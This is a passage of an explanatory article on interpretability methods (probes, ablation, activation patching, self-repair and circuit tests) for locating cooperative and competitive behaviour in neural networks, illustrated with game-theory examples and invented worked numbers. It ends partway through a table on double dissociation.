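# Locating the causes of cooperative and competitive behaviour inside neural networks

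## What does it mean to locate cooperation or competition in a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. Developers choose how to train a network, but they do not write the rules it follows and mostly do not know what those rules are. One common task is localisation, which means finding the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2022. Researchers disturbed a language model's processing of the words "Space Needle", then restored its internal states one at a time to see which of them brought back the answer "Seattle".

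More recently, researchers have asked the same kind of question about social behaviour. They want to know which parts of a network are responsible when it cooperates with a partner or competes against an opponent. This is harder to pose than the question about the Space Needle, where the model either produces the single word "Seattle" or does not, because people use "cooperation" for several behaviours, and a network can show some of them without the others.

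### What a network computes

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At every position in the row, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream: every layer adds its output to it, and later layers read from it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

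h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the stream as it arrives, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition.

The attention part, Attn, consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, weights them, and brings the weighted mixture of their information to the current position. In a prompt that lists the past rounds of a game, a head could carry the partner's last move from the line that mentions it to the position where the model has to answer. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and moves no information between positions. Each neuron computes one number from the stream at its own position, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

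Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP. It therefore makes sense to speak of one part's contribution. But later parts depend on what earlier parts added, so removing one term changes others.

The model uses the stream at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In a game with two possible answers, only two scores matter, so researchers often report the logit difference, for example the score for "Cooperate" minus the score for "Defect". A difference of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means a probability of about 0.88 for "Cooperate".

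Game-playing agents can be much smaller and simpler. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and updates a hidden state, h_t = GRU(o_t, h_{t−1}), where GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a standard type of recurrent network. A policy then turns the hidden state into a probability for each action. Only the hidden state carries over from one step to the next, so any information the network retains about its partner must be in that state.

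A component is any part of a network that a researcher can alter separately, and its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. The obvious components are neurons, heads and layers, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not divide naturally along these lines. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. Many studies therefore work with directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary of directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

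### Two games

Most of these studies borrow games from economics in which two players choose at the same time between cooperating and defecting. Four letters denote the possible payoffs.

| Payoff | Who receives it | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reward) | each player, when both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| T (temptation) | a player who defects while the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
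| P (punishment) | each player, when both defect | 1 | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | a player who cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. In 1965, Rapoport and Chammah studied a repeated form of the game, in which the same two players play many rounds. Researchers still use this form, and *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images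 as well as text.

Swapping the two highest values gives the Stag Hunt, R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by matching the partner, getting 5 rather than 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 rather than 0 if the partner hunts hare, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A player who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 5p from the stag and 3p + (1 − p) from the hare, so the stag is the better choice once p exceeds one third. A player may therefore defect in the Stag Hunt simply because they doubt the partner, whereas such doubt isn't needed to explain defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

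### What counts as cooperating or competing

The easiest way to measure cooperation is to count how often a network picks the action that the experimenter has labelled cooperative, and the easiest way to measure competition is to count how often it defects. These counts can depend on the labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round when the prompt asked only for an action name. They no longer did so when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". A component that raises the rate of cooperation in such a set-up may therefore be responding to a word rather than to anything about the partner.

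Agents can differ in how well they work with a partner even when their interests don't conflict. In Overcooked-AI, both cooks receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense, yet some pairs deliver far more soup than others. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied how fast the partner could prepare ingredients and how fast it could serve, and let the trained agent choose which job the partner did. Agents trained with many different partners outperformed agents without memory and agents trained with only one partner, even when working with unfamiliar partners. They also tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. A component that tracks the partner's speed would help in this task but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

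The competitive counterpart is skill at beating an opponent, and board games are the natural place to look for it. This skill has little to do with defection. A network that can no longer recognise a winning position will lose more games, but it will not have become more cooperative.

One can also mean by cooperation that a player gives weight to what the partner receives. Economists write this as a player who maximises

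own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The weight w that a player gives to a partner's payoff describes a pattern in choices as the payoffs vary, and it need not involve any feeling of concern. Against a cooperating partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates once w exceeds two thirds. Against a defecting partner, a weight above one quarter is enough. The Dictator Game is the cleanest setting because one player divides a sum and the other has no move, so the divider doesn't need to predict or coordinate with anybody. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this game to compare a model's internal features under generous and selfish divisions.

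A player that values a lead maximises its own payoff minus v times its opponent's payoff, where v is the weight it gives to the opponent's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma can't distinguish this player from one that cares only about its own points, because both defect. The Stag Hunt can distinguish them, for example when the partner is certain to hunt stag. A purely self-interested player then hunts stag too and gets 5 points. A player that values a lead compares 5 − 5v for stag with 3 for hare. If v is above 0.4, it hunts hare, giving up two of its own points to leave the partner with nothing.

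So a component may matter for one of these behaviours but not the others. If removing an attention head makes a model defect more often, the head could have carried the word "Cooperate", the partner's record in past rounds, or the partner's payoffs, and we can't tell which from the change in the defection rate alone.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The most common tool for finding out what a component represents is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. Researchers record the activation h on many inputs, label each input with the property of interest (say, whether the partner cooperated in the last round), and fit weights W and b so that Wh + b predicts the label. If the probe does well on held-out inputs, the property is decodable from the activation. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to read the partner's speed from their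 agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the two cooks worked together, but much less for agents that had no control over the partner's job.

A probe is a classifier that the researcher adds to the network, and the network's later layers may not use the information it decodes. Suppose a transformer is playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and layer 12 writes the partner's last move into the residual stream along a direction that no later component reads. A probe on the output of layer 12 will decode the move perfectly, but deleting what the layer wrote along that direction would not change any action score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this formally with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays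 no causal role.

In trained networks too, probes can miss causes and point to things that are not causes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which processes images, to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

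A probe with perfect accuracy may reveal little, as an experiment on games by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos shows. They gave Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, 100 prompts with invented histories of play. The opponent had always defected in half of them and always cooperated in the other half. A probe distinguished the two kinds of history with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer, which, as they point out, was inevitable because the histories were uniform. Because the accuracy was the same at every layer, it doesn't show at which layer the history matters. The model's preferred answer was "Defect" on all 100 prompts, though the history may still have shifted the scores behind that answer.

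Careful probing can provide good evidence that a model has computed a property, but it can't show that the model acts on it. A probe can succeed just because the property is plain in the input, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares its probes with a linear predictor given only the stated facts of the game. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy. On the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, it stayed at chance while the probe did well, which is good evidence that the model had computed these quantities rather than copied them from the prompt. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether a model uses the features a probe relies on when it judges statements true or false. It ranks the same internal features by how heavily the probe relies on them and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Many of the features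 the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models (2026)* tests separately whether a signal of the incentive created by a game's payoffs is available in the activations, whether that signal lines up with the choice the model is forming, and whether changing the signal can shift that choice. Probes could decode the incentive in all four models, which answers only the first question.

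To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the network's activity, either by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may still have been using the information. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour can survive the removal of information because the network holds a second copy or has another route to the same answer.

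It is also easy to read too much into a positive result. Severe damage to a transformer at almost any point will change its rate of cooperation, perhaps because the model can no longer interpret the payoff table, in which case its arithmetic will suffer as well. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses board games to show how a plausible component can be the wrong one. Reinforcement learning had reorganised how a language model's middle layers represented whose turn it was, but steering the model along that representation did not by itself drive the move. A localisation study has to show that the effect is specific both to the component changed and to the behaviour measured.

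## How do ablation and activation patching measure what a component contributes?

An intervention experiment runs a network twice on the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, the researcher overwrites the activation of one component and lets the network compute everything after it as usual. The gap between the two outputs is the component's effect, which Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write as

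effect = P(y | z = z_x) − P(y | do(z = z̃))

Here y is the output, P is a measure of y such as the logit difference, z_x is the component's normal activation on input x, and z̃ is its replacement. The "do" is notation from causal statistics for a value that the experimenter sets. Most of the methods below differ in what they use for z̃, and the meaning of the effect depends on that choice.

### Removing a component

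Suppose a head adds 1.6 to the logit difference between "Cooperate" and "Defect" when the partner cooperated in the last round, and 0.4 when the partner defected. Both histories are equally common. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores any reaction from later layers.)

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which lowers the logit difference by 1.6 after a cooperative round. But 1.0 of this is the head's average contribution, which it adds whatever the partner did, so the result mixes a constant push towards "Cooperate" with information about the partner.

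Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. The head now adds 1.0, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6, which is the part that depends on the history. Resample ablation instead uses the head's output from another, randomly chosen prompt. The logit difference doesn't change if that prompt has a cooperative history and falls by 1.2 if it has a defecting one, so the average fall is again 0.6.

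Zero ablation tests whether the network needs the component at all, while mean and resample ablation test whether it needs what the component conveys about the specific input. Suppose a head pushes a model towards "Cooperate" by the same amount in every game. Replacing the head's output with its average over game prompts would have no effect, even though a researcher might be looking for such a head. Using an average over ordinary text would reveal the head's contribution, since the head presumably does something else there.

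Resampling inserts an activation the network really produced, whereas the average of many activations may be unlike any of them. The disadvantage of resampling is that its results are noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. On average, the replacements removed the layer's own effect on the answer, but single draws varied a lot.

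Researchers have not agreed on one replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, list earlier studies that used zeros and others that added random noise. They propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least. Any remaining drop in performance is then less likely to come from a badly chosen replacement.

### Removing or changing one direction

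Ablating a head or a layer removes everything it carries at once. Projection ablation is narrower. Let h be an activation and d a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of interest. The dot product h·d, called the reading here, measures how far h extends along d. The intervention subtracts exactly that part:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

With h = (5, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 7. Subtracting 7d = (4.2, 5.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. The part of h at right angles to d is unchanged. If the behaviour changes, it depended on something along d. If it doesn't, a later layer may have written the same information back, so a researcher has to repeat the projection at every later layer to keep it out.

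Steering adds a fixed amount of d, and clamping sets the reading to a fixed value c. The table shows how each intervention changes the readings of three prompts, which start at 1, 3 and 7.

| Intervention | Formula | New readings |
|---|---|---|
| Projection ablation | h′ = h − (h·d)d | 0, 0, 0 |
| Steering with α = 2 | h′ = h + αd | 3, 5, 9 |
| Clamping at c = 5 | h′ = h + (c − h·d)d | 5, 5, 5 |

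Projection ablation clamps the reading along d to zero. If readings usually lie between 4 and 8, zero is an unusual value, and clamping to the average reading removes the information with less disruption. Clamping erases the differences between prompts that steering preserves. If d tracked how cooperative the partner had been, clamping would give the model the same signal for a reliable partner as for an unreliable one. Steering would raise the signal by the same amount for every partner, so the model could still treat the reliable partner better.

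Steering and clamping test whether a push along d is enough to change the behaviour, not whether the network normally relies on d. A strong enough push along any of many directions will change what a model does, so a steering result is weak evidence about normal play unless it is paired with a projection ablation.

### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching takes its replacement from a run on a chosen prompt, so a researcher can ask about one specific difference. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard procedure with two facts about cities:

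1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and position, with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

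The researcher then repeats the third step for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

For a game, the source might be a prompt on which the model cooperates, with a logit difference of +2.0, and the target a prompt on which it competes, with −1.0. Copying one head's activation from the cooperative run into the competitive run gives +0.5. The recovered share is the distance that the patch moved the output, divided by the whole distance between the two runs:

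recovered share = (patched − target) / (source − target) = (0.5 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5

A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that it made the competitive run as cooperative as the source. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same normalisation. Half the distance is a lot for one head, but the other heads' shares need not add up to the remaining half. Because components interact, the shares from separate patches can add up to less than 1 or much more than 1.

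The result also depends on the size of the patch. Copying the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer always gives a share of 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with such coarse patches and then narrowing down to heads, neurons or features.

The two runs can also come from two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and copies activations from a specialised model into the base model. Researchers could use this design to compare a model trained to cooperate with the model it started from. Both kinds of patching show where information takes effect during a run, but the responsible parameters may be elsewhere. For example, a head might pass on a signal that training caused a layer several steps before it to produce. *Weight Patching*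 therefore swaps parameters as well as activations.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The example above put a cooperative activation into a competitive run to see whether it restores cooperation, which researchers call "denoising". The reverse, "noising", puts a competitive activation into the cooperative run to see whether it breaks cooperation. Suppose noising lowers the logit difference from +2.0 to +1.4. The lost share is then (2.0 − 1.4) / 3.0 = 0.2, which differs from the share restored above even though the head and the prompts are the same. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, supports both directions and scales noising the same way, so 1.0 means the patch removed the whole preference.

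Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and use logic gates to show why. Suppose two heads both carry the partner's last move. Later layers might favour "Cooperate" if either head signals cooperation (an OR gate) in one network, but only if both do (an AND gate) in another.

| Patch | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Break one head in the cooperative run | stays at +2.0 (lost share 0) | falls to −1.0 (lost share 1) |
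| Restore one head in the competitive run | rises to +2.0 (recovered share 1) | stays at −1.0 (recovered share 0) |

Researchers who only broke heads would conclude that neither head matters in the first network, and those who only restored heads would conclude the same about the second. Heimersheim and Nanda point to both cases in real transformers, which sometimes have backup heads that can do the same job and also have heads that depend on the output of an earlier head.

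Restoring can also miss components that a circuit needs, as in an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Breaking reveals the head, the neuron and both input words, but restoring reveals only the neuron, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the effect of the head's output. A late component with a high recovered share may therefore only be where the work of many earlier components arrives.

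Patching components in pairs would expose redundancy, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. Mondorf and colleagues search over whole sets instead. They give every activation a switch m, which they train to be 1 (keep the normal value) or 0 (use the ablation value), and they penalise the number of switches left on:

z′ = m·z_x + (1 − m)·z̃

This method keeps both heads when both are needed, since switching either off would spoil the output. When either head is enough, the penalty favours keeping just one, so the result can omit a head that is active in the normal network. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise for a small set that reproduces the behaviour and do not aim for completeness.

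### Tracing a path and estimating effects

Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream, so it doesn't show how the head's information reaches the answer. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. Suppose head A in layer 10 carries the partner's last move and head B in layer 20 affects the answer. The researcher first saves A's output from the source run. In the target run, B alone receives a residual stream in which A's target output has been swapped for the saved one:

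x_B′ = x_B − a_target + a_source

B computes its output from this altered stream, and the run continues with that output. Any change in the answer must therefore come from A's effect on B. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a network in which A affects the answer through B from one in which A affects it directly and B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can, because only the second network has a direct connection from A to the output.

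Zhang and Nanda show that simple patching can miss parts of a circuit. They studied a known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that identifies who receives the object in a sentence. Given a text in which John and Mary went to an office and John gave a book to someone, the model answers "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of John and patched single heads, they detected only one of the three using the logit difference. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

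All of this is slow. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that each layer and position needs its own additional run. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. For a measure of the output L, such as the logit difference, it computes

effect ≈ (a_source − a_target) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is how fast L changes as the activation a starts to move away from its value in the target run. Estimates for all the components together require only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients.

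The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. If L = a² and the activation moves from 0 to 2, L rises by 4, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. The same problem occurs with redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to produce cooperation in a run, changing one slightly hardly affects the output, so the gradient is close to zero for both. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with slower, more reliable tools.

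### Activations that never occur in normal use

A large effect can mean that the component matters, or that the replacement values disrupted the rest of the network. A layer that has only received inputs in a certain range may behave unpredictably when given zeros. *reward-lens* warns that zero ablation is especially prone to this problem.

Zhang and Nanda found the problem in a widely used form of patching. The researchers in the 2022 Space Needle study had disturbed the words by adding random noise to their vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and a larger version of GPT-2, and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with replaced words. Across different group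 sizes, replacing words gave peaks a fifth to a half as high as adding noise did.

Zhang and Nanda then used the name circuit to look for the reason. On normal sentences, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference when Zhang and Nanda had replaced words (a share of 1.04), but only about half of it (0.49) when they had added noise. The noise therefore seems to have disrupted the mechanism that picks a name, as well as hiding which name was which. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and word replacement gave the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks, so sharper peaks don't by themselves show that a method is wrong.

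Even when each activation comes from a natural prompt, patching can combine activations that may never occur together, such as a head's output from a cooperative run and a residual stream from a competitive one. To avoid this, researchers can choose two prompts that differ as little as possible, so that the copied activation fits the run it is copied into. With steering, they can record activations on ordinary prompts and keep the altered activations within that range.

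Results from patching groups of layers also call for caution. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching several MLP layers together with the sum of their separate effects, and the joint effect typically peaked at least 20% higher. With five layers and added noise, its peak was 1.75 times as high. A claim that cooperation "sits in layers 14 to 18" may therefore describe the combined effect of those layers, with each having little effect on its own.

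### When later layers make up for the loss

The name circuit contains backup heads that take over when a researcher removes a name mover. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and named it the Hydra effect. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, and measured how every later layer changed.

A component's direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's score, with all other components held at their normal values. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the component is removed and later layers can adjust their outputs. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the score of "Cooperate". If a researcher removes it and a later head then adds 0.7 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.3. Judged by this total effect, the head looks less than a third as important as its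 direct effect suggests.

McGrath and colleagues observed roughly this in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of the repair came from attention layers that increased their output. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the repair.

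Their study covered whole layers and one kind of prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended it to individual attention heads, several families of models and the full range of training text. Self-repair occurred there too, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the later layers added back more than the ablation had removed. Because of this variation, multiplying an ablation result by a standard factor can't correct for self-repair.

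More recent work suggests that layers partly offset one another even without intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream and found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly oppose the contribution of the layer before it. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer in some cases added something in the same direction as what was missing. They caution that this response may come from a separate repair mechanism, because complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

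This result affects steering. If a researcher adds a small vector Δ along a direction that the next layer corrects with strength λ, about (1 + λ)Δ remains after that layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that among the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, many had λ near −1, which cancels nearly all of the addition, while others had λ near 0.5, which enlarges it by about half. A steering attempt may therefore fail because of how the next layer responds rather than because of the concept. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that this is why others needed to raise features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. If so, overcoming the correction would require values that the network never meets in normal use.

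Many of the lessons about patching come from GPT-2, one of the two model families without this mutual correction, so they may not fully apply to the newer models researchers now use for games.

To account for self-repair, researchers can report the direct effect next to the total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation. They can also ablate the suspected backups together with the original component, or restore the component in a run that lacks the behaviour. The direct effect isn't enough on its own because it misses everything the component does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects. A head that writes the partner's last move to the residual stream in an early layer would probably show the same pattern.

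### The choice of prompts and of the measure

Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the source prompt and the target prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts that ask which country a person leads, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

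Patching between a game prompt that begins "You are a cooperative player" and one that begins "You are a competitive player" identifies components that carry the instruction. Changing only the partner's last move identifies components that track the partner, and changing only the temptation payoff identifies those that handle incentives. The choice of which word to change in a sentence also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first mention of John along with Mary, instead of the second mention of John, nearly all their methods found the three name movers that they had mostly missed before.

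A patch can copy more information than the researcher intended, so researchers need to check what was copied. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch with a source prompt that follows the same rule but uses different, random tokens, and again with randomly chosen heads. It attributes an effect to the circuit only if that effect is larger than the effects of both controls.

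The choice of output measure can also change the conclusion. In the worked example, the head moved the logit difference from −1.0 to +0.5, recovering half the distance to the source run. If "Cooperate" and "Defect" are the only two answers, the probability of "Cooperate" rises from 0.27 to 0.62, against 0.88 in the source run, so the recovered share is 0.58. If we count only which answer is more probable, the share is 1, because "Cooperate" overtook "Defect". A second head that moved the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.1 would recover 0.3 on the logit scale but 0 on this last measure, because "Defect" would still be more probable.

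Probabilities also hide effects near 0 and 1. A model that cooperates in every round might have a logit difference of +8. A patch that halves it to +4 lowers the probability of cooperation only from 0.9997 to 0.98, and the model keeps cooperating. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects by probability, they missed one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. After the change of words, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further.

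They recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, who warn that it can rise either because the right answer's score goes up or because the wrong answer's score goes down. A patch that damages the model so badly that it scores both answers equally gives a logit difference of 0. In the worked example, that counts as a recovered share of (0 + 1.0) / 3.0, or one third, even though no cooperative information has entered the run. The separate scores of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the probability of other words help to reveal this. If probability shifts towards words that are not moves in the game, the patch has damaged the model.

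## Which tests show that a circuit causes the behaviour?

Patching and ablation identify components that each have some effect on the behaviour. Researchers usually then claim that a subset of these components, with the connections between them, produces the behaviour, and call that subset a circuit. The components' separate effects can't establish this claim because components interact, so researchers have to test the circuit as a whole. There are several tests, and a circuit can pass some and fail others.

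In the formulas below, m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference or the success rate. Its value is m(full) in the intact network, m(full∖C) after ablating only the circuit C, m(C) after ablating everything except C, and m(none) after ablating everything.

### Removing the circuit and keeping only the circuit

The least demanding test is necessity, which asks how much damage the loss of the circuit does:

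damage = m(full) − m(full∖C)

If there is little damage, the network either doesn't need the circuit or has a backup. Large damage is harder to interpret, because removing any large enough set of components will hurt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also remove a random set R from outside the circuit and report

necessity = (m(full∖R) − m(full∖C)) / m(full)

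If accuracy is 80% for the intact network, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. A value near 0 means that removing the circuit lowers accuracy about as much as removing random components. The random set must have the same number of heads as the circuit and the same number of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so removing a random set made mostly of heads could lower accuracy far too little for a fair comparison.

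Sufficiency asks whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. The usual score is faithfulness:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, then the faithfulness score is F = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. A low score means that the circuit is missing components that contribute to the behaviour. A score above 1 is also a mismatch, since the circuit then favours the answer more strongly than the full network does, typically because it leaves out components that suppress the answer. The full network always scores 1, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the size of the circuit.

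A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the network uses. Completeness tests for this by damaging the circuit and the full network in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit,

m(C∖K) ≈ m(full∖K)

In the earlier network where either of two heads is enough for cooperation, a circuit that contains only head A is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both the circuit and the full network shows that the circuit lacks a backup. The full network stays at +2.0 because of head B, while the circuit falls to its fully ablated value.

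Checking every subset of a circuit is rarely possible, because a circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead propose removing the whole circuit and testing whether the remaining network's scores still depend statistically on the intact network's scores across prompts. If so, some of the information needed for the task lies outside the circuit.

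Minimality is the opposite concern, that the circuit contains passengers. For each connection e, Shi and colleagues measure the average change in the score s when they remove it:

δ(e) = average of |s(C) − s(C∖e)|

To estimate how much the behaviour changes when a useless connection is removed, researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections and measure the change, repeating this many times. If removing one of the circuit's original connections has no larger effect, that connection is probably unnecessary. The rest of the circuit may still cause the behaviour, but a claim such as "these 40 heads produce cooperation" would include too many heads.

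Minimality and completeness can conflict. A complete circuit contains both of the redundant heads above, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so a minimality test that removes one head at a time would count both as unnecessary.

### Chance, new prompts and variation between prompts

Anyone who measures a thousand components and keeps the largest effect will find a large effect, even if all of them are noise. One safeguard is a comparison with chance. For a direction in activation space, this means drawing N random directions, scaling them to the same length, applying the same intervention and computing

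p = (1 + number of random directions with at least as large an effect) / (1 + N)

If none of 99 random directions matches the chosen one's effect, p is 0.01. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any direction the network uses. A harder control uses directions along which the network's activations vary, such as the difference between the average activations on two arbitrary groups of game prompts.

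Researchers also need to evaluate the circuit on prompts they didn't use to find it. Li and Subramani searched for circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measured ablations on another 200. In a game, new prompts with the same action names would not reveal that a component responds to the word "Cooperate", so researchers also need prompts with new names and payoffs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that circuits depend heavily on the examples used to find them and often fail on inputs of a different kind.

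A circuit can also work on average without describing what happens on most prompts. To measure consistency, Li and Subramani find a separate circuit C_i for each prompt i, then build a task circuit S from the components that appear in at least a chosen share of them, for example half. Reuse is the part of each prompt's circuit that S covers, averaged over the prompts:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

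If reuse is low, the search method may be noisy, or the network may be using several mechanisms that averaging has merged. For example, a model could cooperate on some prompts because the partner has been reliable and on others because the prompt mentions friendship.

### Specificity and double dissociation

None of the tests so far rules out a circuit that the network needs for everything, such as one that reads numbers. Researchers have to measure the network's performance on other tasks to rule this out.

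The invented results below show a network's success rates on a cooperative task and a competitive task with different sets of components removed. Damage is the drop from the intact network's success rate, in percentage points.

| Removed | Cooperative task | Competitive task | Damage to cooperative task | Damage to competitive task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | – | – | – |
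| Set C | 40% | 78% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Set D | 88% | 35% | 2 | 45 | −43 |
| Random set | 86% | 77% | 4 | 3 | 1 |

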